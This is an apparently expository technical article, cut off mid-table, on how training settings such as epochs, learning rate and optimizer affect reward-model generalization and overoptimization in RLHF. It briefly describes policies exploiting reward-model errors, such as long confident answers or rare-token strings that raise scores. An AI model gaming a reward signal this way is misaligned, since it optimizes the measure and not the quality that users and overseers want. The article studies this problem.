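# How optimizer and regularization choices affect the generalization of reward models

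## Reward models, learned critics and the training settings at issue

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled by a person or another model. They then train a second network, the policy, to produce responses that score well. The policy is usually a language model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Training Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, presents the three steps of OpenAI's InstructGPT as the early standard recipe: tune a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model from the tuned model, then run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. Newer recipes have more stages and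 get much of their reward from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Some, including DeepSeek R1's, still use reward models for general preferences.

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, but its scores matter most on text outside that set. How well it generalizes depends on those comparisons and on the underlying language model. It may also depend on training settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of each update, the strength of regularization (penalties and other constraints on the network), and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes).

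### From a pair of responses to a loss

A language model turns a text into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its final layer turns each vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, engineers usually replace that final layer with a "scalar head", a single vector of weights w. The score is the dot product r = w·h, where h is the vector at the last token, called the last hidden state.

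The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, which the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label:

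loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, the chosen response gives 100 °C and the rejected one gives 90 °C. This example uses hidden states with three entries, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Let w = (0.5, −1.0, 0.2), with h = (2, 0, 1) for the chosen response and h = (1, 0.3, 1) for the rejected one. The scores are then 1.2 and 0.4, and the margin, the chosen score minus the rejected one, is 0.8. The model gives the label a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.371.

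Training adjusts w using the gradient of the loss, which Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* as −σ(−margin) times the difference between the two hidden states. In the example, the gradient is −0.31 × (1, −0.3, 0). A plain gradient step of size 0.1 moves w to about (0.531, −1.009, 0.2), which raises the margin to 0.834 and lowers the loss to 0.361. Training also changes the layers beneath the head, and therefore h, and most of the later growth in margins comes from these changes in h.

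| Margin | Model's probability for the label | Loss | Factor σ(−margin) in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Because only the difference enters the loss, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. More generally, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt is therefore not comparable with a score of 3 on another, or with a score from a second reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians and minimums across several models, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores, which determines the constant.

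The loss also does not determine how large a margin should be. It approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its scores. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how this can cause harm, using an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once. Response 1 wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and the best-fitting value of its score minus response 3's is then plus infinity. If response 3 wins instead, which has probability 0.27, the best fit is minus infinity, and a policy that follows the fitted scores settles on response 3 despite its true reward of 0.

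In practice, training stops while the margins are still finite, and regularization often pulls the weights towards zero, so the final margins depend partly on the training settings.

### How a policy uses the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without retraining the policy. Researchers measure how far this selection moves the output from the policy's ordinary behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and most papers use this bound as its value. The bound grows slowly, from 1.8 nats at 16 samples to 8.4 nats at 12,500, the most that Coste, Anwar and colleagues drew per prompt in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*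 (2023).

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's own weights. The objective is the average score of the policy's responses minus a KL penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Training subtracts a penalty from each response's score, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 20 times more probable gets a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.90. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

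In principle, the free constant C(x) affects neither use. Best-of-n compares responses to one prompt, and the ideal solution of the penalized objective weights each response by exp(r/β) and then normalizes within the prompt, so the constant cancels. The reward scale, meaning the typical size of score differences, does not affect best-of-n, but it does affect the penalized objective, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore produce different policies under reinforcement learning.

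### Verifiers and value functions

Some of the evidence about training settings comes from networks related to reward models. A verifier predicts whether a solution is correct. It is trained on single solutions marked right or wrong, so its scores have a fixed zero, but its usual loss, binary cross-entropy, also keeps falling as its outputs grow more extreme. A value function predicts future reward from a state, such as a half-finished response, or from a state and an action. It learns by regression towards numerical targets, so each input has a finite best output, but in reinforcement learning the targets move as the policy changes. Lambert notes that verifiers and value functions can share an architecture but differ in what they predict and where their targets come from. The term "learned critic" covers reward models, verifiers and value functions. A result about a value function is at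 most indirect evidence about a reward model.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A reward model is out-of-distribution when the prompts, the responses or both differ from its training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested prompt shift and response shift separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For prompt shift, they trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labellers had judged both sets, so the results do not reflect a change of labellers. For response shift, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and collected new responses from Llama 3 models that had not supplied any of the training responses.

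Both shifts can also occur together. Hong and colleagues built four test sets: familiar prompts and response models, new prompts only, new response models only, and both new. The training responses came from 17 language models, and the unfamiliar responses came from four others, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration depends on the reward scale and accuracy does not, so a training setting can change calibration without changing accuracy.

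Optimizing the policy causes a further shift. The preference data stay fixed while the policy moves towards high-scoring responses, which the data may not cover. Unlike a change of topic, this shift favours errors that raise the score, because a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overrated responses therefore become more common, and a test set of new prompts will not contain them in the same proportion. One remedy is to collect fresh labels on the new policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that this overoptimisation tends to decrease over successive rounds of labelling and retraining.

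### Overfitting, overoptimization and the gold reward model

A reward model overfits when, during its own training, it improves on its training pairs and gets worse on held-out pairs of the same kind. Overoptimization happens later and concerns the policy, when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that in overfitting, the training and held-out results measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimization the measure no longer tracks the goal. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Hong and colleagues, however, use "over-optimization" for a reward model whose accuracy rises on familiar data and stagnates or drops on unfamiliar data, which is a failure of generalization in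 the reward model and involves no policy.

Overoptimization can occur without overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score equal to true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among responses selected for a high score, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, true quality is expected to rise by half as much as the score. True quality still rises with the score here, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, so either the noise in real reward models does not fit these assumptions or something else caused the fall.

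To measure such a fall, an experimenter must know the true quality of many responses, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, a large fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters that stands in for human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they did so. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines. A better proxy has a higher or later peak.

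Later studies have kept this design but changed the models and data. Coste and colleagues used open models and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs, because human annotators often agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold score grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

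The design makes true quality easy to measure, but only by defining it as the output of another neural network. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, exploiting that weakness will register as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They trained on human labels and judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because the larger model might share the smaller ones' errors, they also had a separate language model compare the responses.

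### Where the training settings enter

AdamW, the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight θ in the network: m, an average of recent gradients, and v, an average of their squares. At update number t, with g as the gradient of the loss on the current batch of pairs, it computes

m ← b₁·m + (1 − b₁)·g

v ← b₂·v + (1 − b₂)·g²

m̂ = m/(1 − b₁ᵗ), v̂ = v/(1 − b₂ᵗ)

θ ← θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − η·λ·θ

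The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the step size. A schedule changes η during the run, typically raising it from zero over the first updates (warmup) and lowering it later. Weight decay, the last term, shrinks each weight by the fraction η·λ at every update. The number of updates equals the number of comparisons times the number of epochs (full passes over the data), divided by the batch size. A different optimizer, such as Muon, replaces the middle term of the last line with another rule.

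At the first update, m̂ is g and √v̂ is the absolute value of g, so dividing by √v̂ means that every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly η. In the boiling-point example, the gradients for the first two head weights are −0.31 and 0.093, yet AdamW moves both by the same amount in opposite directions. The division also partly offsets the shrinking of the gradient as margins grow. Once most pairs have large margins, plain gradient descent takes very small steps, while AdamW scales the small gradients back up as the earlier, larger ones decay out of v̂.

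Aouad and colleagues trained for one epoch with a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, no warmup, weight decay of 10⁻³ and batches of 600 comparisons. Their smallest run, on 600 comparisons, took one update, and their largest took 500. Over 500 updates, a weight that moved in the same direction every time would change by about 0.005, compared with a typical starting size of 0.02 for weights in the head. Weight decay shrank the weights by about five parts in a million over the largest run, so it had practically no effect. Because the number of updates rose with the amount of data, the growth they attribute to data could partly reflect longer training.

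Lin and colleagues also trained their reward models for one epoch, but at half that learning rate, while Coste and colleagues trained theirs for five epochs. Coste and colleagues report that combining five reward models conservatively, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores, practically eliminates overoptimization under best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it, because all the members can share the same error. The two groups also differed in their base models, the source of their labels and how they judged the final policy, so the number of epochs is only one possible explanation for the different results. Do the number of passes, the learning rate, the regularizers and the optimizer change what a reward model does out of distribution, and if so, by enough to explain the conflicts between published results?

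## How much equally accurate reward models differ outside their training data

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce reward models with different weights, because the seed typically sets the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the comparisons. The effect of any training setting therefore has to be compared with the variation from changing only the seed. Suppose a reward model trained with Muon is two percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar pairs than one trained with AdamW. That is evidence about the optimizer only if two AdamW runs with different seeds would usually differ by less.

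### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which model it returns. These models may behave quite differently on other data.

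One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early case counts equally well, but the standard equations predict that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second.

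Reward models that fit the same preference data about equally well can also differ outside it. If the better summaries in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model that scores length may rank held-out pairs about as well as one that scores coverage. The difference shows only when a policy starts writing long summaries that cover little.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model many times with new seeds, check that the copies do equally well on ordinary held-out data, and then test them on shifted data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings,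 it was only 0.2 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies did best on corrupted images. The spread between seeds depended heavily on the kind of shift, though the figures themselves do not carry over to reward models.

### Changing only the seed

Eisenstein and colleagues ran this kind of test on reward models. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns from unlabelled text. Each pretraining run used a different seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times on the task data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 models for every task and size, all fine-tuned on the same task data with the same learning rate and batch size.

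Two of the tasks used ordinary reward models trained on human comparisons, either of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) or of an assistant's replies in a dialogue (Helpfulness). The third, XSum/NLI, used critics trained to judge whether one text supports another, so they are closer to verifiers. The table gives the mean held-out accuracy of each group of 25 models in per cent, with the standard deviation.

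| Model size (parameters) | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The 25 models in a group are nearly interchangeable by this measure. Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-n sampling and checked how often two models picked the same response from the same candidates. With 64 summaries to choose from, random choices would agree on 1.6 per cent of prompts. Two 3-billion-parameter models agreed on 43 per cent if they came from the same pretraining run, and on 26 per cent if they did not.

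| Model size (parameters) | TL;DR, best of 64: same pretraining run | TL;DR, best of 64: different runs | Helpfulness, best of 32: same pretraining run | Helpfulness, best of 32: different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 50.6% | 32.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 46.6% | 34.5% |

The 43 per cent figure is the more useful baseline for judging the effect of training settings. Two reward models from the same pretraining run start with identical weights, except in any newly added scoring layer, and learn from the same comparisons under the same settings. They differ mainly in the order of the data and the starting weights of that new layer. Eisenstein and colleagues do not list what the fine-tuning seed controlled, and two smaller sources of variation may also contribute. They used dropout, which switches off a random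 5 per cent of the network's units at each step, and they chose each model's final checkpoint by its validation results. Together, these differences change the chosen summary for more than half of the prompts, even though none is a deliberate change to the training recipe. Changing the pretraining seed as well lowers agreement from 43 to 26 per cent.

Larger reward models were more accurate, but among models that shared a pretraining run, the larger ones agreed with each other less often. On TL;DR, agreement fell from 59 per cent at the smallest size to 43 per cent at the largest. The variation between seeds in a small reward model may therefore understate the variation in a large one.

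Disagreement about the top choice can exaggerate the problem, because the best two of 64 summaries may be almost equally good. The scores that models give to each other's choices are a better measure of how much the disagreement matters. For the largest TL;DR models, a randomly drawn summary scored 0.67 on average. The summary that a model picked from 64 scored 2.88 according to that model, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from other runs. Selection therefore raised the model's own score by 2.21, but the gain was only 89 per cent as large when scored by models from the same run and 76 per cent as large when scored by models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent improvement thus disappeared when models from other runs did the scoring. The the true overestimate could be larger, because this comparison does not reveal errors common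 to all 25 models.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike as the policy trained, especially under a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs.

### Raw scores vary more than margins

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a later paper by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, measured how much the scores themselves vary across ten reward models on four sets of test pairs. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged between 4.2 and 5.6, depending on the test set, or a standard deviation of a little over 2. The margin between the preferred and rejected responses varied much less across models. Its variance averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat, 1.56 on safety prompts, 0.80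 on harder chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, which explains most of that contrast. The ten models could learn different constants while largely agreeing about which response was better. The variance of the margins is therefore the relevant figure for comparing optimizers, because the spread of raw scores mostly reflects these constants, which should not affect the policy.

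The ten models share all their weights except those in their scalar heads, although the main text describes them as independently trained. According to the appendix, Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, for one epoch. They then froze everything except its scalar head, attached nine more heads and trained all ten for another half epoch. Only the heads' 20,480 weights (2,048 each) could change in this second stage, and every head saw the same batches in the same order. The models therefore differ mostly because their heads started from different weights, and also because the original head had already been trained for an epoch. Retraining the whole network with ten seeds would also let the hidden states differ, and would probably produce more varied margins.

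*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes ten Gemma reward models with the same base model, number of training steps and freezing procedure. The two papers appear to report the same ensemble, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

### Changing the base model or the data

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, provide the best comparison of these differences with those that come from the starting network and the preference data. They built a test of 1,865 prompts and trained 120 reward models to study it. About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and most of the responses come from a pool of 20 language models. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. The prompts fall into six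 areas: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic (called Focus) and questions with several equally good answers (called Ties). The overall score is the unweighted average of the six area scores.

Malik and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the base model and the data. They used two collections of comparisons. Tulu has 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Skywork has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows overall scores for some of the base models, with dashes where they report no result.

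| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | – | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

The first three base models in the table share a pretraining run. The Allen Institute for AI trained Llama 3.1 8B Base further to make Tulu 3 8B SFT, and Meta trained it further to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With the same preference data, the reward model built on Llama Instruct scored 7.9 points higher than the one built on Llama Base. The equivalent gap for Qwen was 5.1 points. Further stages of the Tulu recipe made little difference, since reward models built on three successive stages scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7.

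The effect of the data depended on the base model. Training on both collections instead of the Tulu collection alone added 3.4 points for Llama Instruct, 4.7 for Tulu and 9.6 for Qwen Instruct. Scores in individual categories changed more than the averages did, and in opposite directions. With the Tulu base model, the best reward model trained on Skywork data scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on factuality, while the best one trained on Tulu data scored 71.3 and 74.3.

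The base model also influences which language models' answers a reward model favours. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This tendency remained when the researchers grouped the reward models by training data.

Each score in the table is the best that Malik and colleagues obtained for that combination across learning rates, numbers of epochs and seeds. None of the settings they tried on Llama Base closed its 7.9-point gap to Llama Instruct's best score. But the best score also tends to be higher for combinations with more runs. If runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of nine will beat the average by about 1.2 points and the best of two by about 0.5. Malik and colleagues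 did most of their early tuning on the Tulu base and do not report the number of runs behind each score. Gaps of less than a point in the table could therefore reflect unequal tuning, but gaps of five or eight points are much harder to explain that way.

### How large an effect of the optimizer would have to be

The same paper gives limited evidence of how much scores on unfamiliar data vary between runs. It lists two pairs of reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs within each pair. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9. Malik and colleagues do not say what differed within each pair. If only the seed differed, these gaps imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. An estimate from two pairs is rough, but it is close to the 0.8 points that Eisenstein and colleagues measured on familiar data with 25 models.

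With a standard deviation of 0.8, two runs of an identical recipe will differ by more than 2.2 points about one time in twenty. A comparison with one run per optimizer should therefore show a gap of well over two points before the difference is attributed to the optimizer. Detecting smaller effects requires repeated runs. The next table gives the number of seeds per optimizer that a standard t-test needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

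| Standard deviation between seeds | True difference of 1 point | True difference of 2 points | True difference of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 12 seeds | 4 seeds | 2 seeds |
| 2 points | 64 seeds | 17 seeds | 4 seeds |

The lower row is included because some shifts may produce a much larger spread. None of the studies above measured the out-of-distribution accuracy of reward models across many fully retrained seeds, and the spread among D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers reached about 2 points on their most sensitive tests. An experimenter should measure the spread on the shift being studied before choosing the number of seeds.

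Extra seeds do not remove the error from having a limited set of test prompts. On RewardBench 2, a model with an overall score near 68 has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points from this source, treating the Ties score as a simple accuracy. The error in the difference between two models is usually smaller than their separate errors suggest, because both are tested on the same prompts and tend to get the same ones wrong. Scores for a single area are less certain. The instruction-following score, which uses only 160 prompts, has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

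An effect can pass these tests and still be too small to explain why published studies disagree. Differences in base model or preference data alone could separate two studies' reward models by 3 to 10 points, and a one-point optimizer effect would account for little of that gap.

A study of optimizers should also compare more than accuracy, since Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy but chose different summaries. It should start every run from the same pretrained network and record how often two reward models pick the same response, both when they share an optimizer and when they don't. If agreement is about 43 per cent in both cases, changing the optimizer has altered the choices no more than changing the seed.

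## Passes over the data and early stopping

To avoid overfitting, developers often train reward models for only one epoch, so the network sees each comparison once. The training loss would keep falling for many more epochs, so this is a form of early stopping, which means ending a run, or choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), before the training loss reaches its minimum. Experiments since 2022 support the one-epoch rule for some datasets and learning rates and contradict it for others, partly because the researchers measured different things.

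### The source of the one-epoch rule

The rule goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Ouyang and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and trained it on contractors' rankings of four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. When trained for more than one epoch, the reward model quickly overfitted, and its loss on held-out comparisons clearly rose. Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for the rise and do not say whether accuracy also fell.

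*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports overfitting within a single epoch. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the pairs from all the prompts were shuffled together, the same response could contribute to eight separate updates in one pass, and the reward model overfitted. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch limited each response to one update per epoch. This stopped the overfitting and improved held-out loss and accuracy.

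Repeated updates on the same responses therefore seem to harm generalization, and the number of epochs measures this repetition only roughly. If a dataset pairs every response with three others and shuffles the pairs, one epoch trains the network on each response three times.

In the same project, Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy to imitate human-written responses before starting reinforcement learning. The policy's held-out loss began to rise after one epoch, but its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, so the researchers trained it for 16 epochs and chose the final models by reward-model score. This result concerns a policy rather than a reward model, but it is a reason to ask what else happens to a reward model when its held-out loss rises.

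### Evidence from later reward models

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that later epochs hurt generalization too. When they trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 6,766 human-labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, training for more than one epoch led to a much higher held-out loss and lower accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. They do not report the size of either change. One epoch took only 53 updates with batches of 128 pairs, so the model overfitted in a short run. A 70-billion-parameter model may be able to memorize a few thousand pairs very quickly.

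Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, saw little harm after five epochs. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets:

- WebGPT, with 18,000 training pairs of answers to general questions, labelled by people
- Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers, labelled by the number of upvotes each received
- RLCD, with 40,000 pairs of synthetic dialogue responses

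They report that held-out accuracy had not fallen significantly by the fifth epoch, but do not give the accuracy for each epoch or the losses. They trained these five-epoch models only to study how training progressed. For the reward models they used to train policies, they stopped training when held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs.

The five-epoch models may have memorized very little. Singhal and colleagues averaged each training pair's margin over epochs two to five and found most of the averages close to zero. A network that had memorized its labels would give nearly all these pairs large positive margins. Singhal and colleagues also seem to have trained small added matrices instead of all the network's weights, which could have slowed memorization.

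Malik and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, varying the number of epochs and the learning rate in their RewardBench 2 experiments. The table gives the overall scores, where "Tulu base" is Tulu 3 8B SFT and "Qwen base" is Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, Tulu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
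| Tulu base, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu base, Tulu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen base, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two runs of the same recipe should seldom differ by more than 2.2 points. By that standard, the second epoch helped the Tulu base on Tulu data at the two lower learning rates and hurt it at the highest. The gains of 1.1 and 0.3 points in the last two rows could be chance. The third epoch lowered the score in every row, by 1.4 points on average, but only the 3.1-point drop at the highest learning rate is large enough to be convincing on its own. Malik and colleagues dropped three-epoch runs from their later experiments. For eight of 18 combinations of base model and data, their best reward model had trained for two epochs.

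The number of epochs and the learning rate partly substitute for each other. Their product is a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. Three epochs at 10⁻⁶ have the same product as one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and both runs scored 60.0. Across the nine runs with the Tulu base and Tulu data, the score rises from 57.2 to 63.5 as the product grows from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶, then falls to 49.8 at 6 × 10⁻⁵. A second epoch can therefore correct undertraining at a low learning rate but add to overtraining at a high one. InstructGPT's reward model used a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, three times the best rate in this sweep, which may be one reason extra epochs hurt it. The two projects also differed in base model, batch size and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

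Dataset size probably matters as well. The Tulu collection has 40 times as many pairs as the set Wang and colleagues used, and the Tulu base has about a ninth as many parameters as their model. Both differences should slow memorization. To separate their effects, an experimenter could train one base model on subsets of a large dataset and vary the number of epochs for each subset.

### How loss can rise while accuracy holds

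Held-out loss and held-out accuracy can move independently, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size. Suppose a reward model gives every held-out pair a margin of the same size m, positive where it ranks the pair correctly and negative where it doesn't. If the share it ranks correctly is p, its average loss is

loss = log(1 + e^−m) + (1 − p)·m

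The first term shrinks as the margins grow, and the second is the extra loss from confident mistakes. The table shows the result for a model that ranks 70 per cent of pairs correctly throughout.

| Size of every margin | Model's confidence in its choice | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 70% | 0.624 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.611 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.727 |
| 4 | 98% | 70% | 1.218 |

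The loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, at m = log(p/(1 − p)), or 0.85 here. At a margin of 2 it is already higher than 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score. Real margins vary in size, but this kind of overconfidence adds a lot to the loss on preference data. Ouyang and colleagues found their contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so even a very good reward model will disagree with many held-out labels.

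Training for more epochs tends to increase the scale of the scores, because larger margins keep lowering the training loss after the rankings are right. If the only change is that all scores grow fourfold, best-of-n sampling picks the same responses, and multiplying the KL coefficient β by four restores the original balance between reward and KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A rise in held-out loss is therefore easy to correct if it comes from uniform overconfidence.

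Some of the harm in these studies went beyond overconfidence. Uniformly larger margins cannot lower accuracy, yet Wang and colleagues' models became less accurate on RewardBench. Zhu and colleagues saw held-out accuracy drop noticeably on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) comparisons, though much less on the TL;DR summaries. The loss reported for InstructGPT and the accuracy reported by Singhal and colleagues do not contradict each other, because both could come from a reward model that keeps its rankings but becomes too confident.

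The choice of loss may affect how many epochs a reward model can tolerate. Wang and colleagues trained their regression reward models for two epochs to predict a helpfulness rating between 0 and 4. Those ratings limit how far the scores can grow, whereas the scores of their best Bradley–Terry model ranged from about −35 to 5. However, they took the two-epoch setting from earlier work, so they did not directly compare how well the two kinds of model tolerate additional epochs.

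### Early stopping in a bandit problem

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of why early stopping works. They study a bandit problem, which here means a single prompt, a fixed list of possible responses and a separate adjustable score for each response. This setup has no neural network, so the effect of each comparison is easy to calculate.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons of response A with a reference response, and A wins 60 of them. It contains only one comparison of response B with the same reference, and B wins. If the reference's score is fixed at zero, the score that best fits A's record is log(60/40) ≈ 0.405, which predicts that A wins 60 per cent of the time. B has no best score, because every increase makes its single win more probable. Full maximum likelihood (minimizing the training loss completely) therefore puts B infinitely far above A on the evidence of one comparison.

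A single gradient step gives the opposite ranking. While all scores are equal, the model gives every outcome a probability of one half, so each win raises a response's score by the same amount and each loss lowers it by that amount. After one step of size α on the average loss over n comparisons,

score = α·(wins − losses)/(2n)

A has a net record of +20 and B has +1. With α = 1 and n = 101, A's score is 0.099 and B's is 0.005. Zhu and colleagues omit the factor 1/(2n) from their theorem, which does not affect the ranking. The next table continues the example with more steps of the same size.

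| Gradient steps | A's score (60 wins, 40 losses) | B's score (1 win, 0 losses) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.049 |
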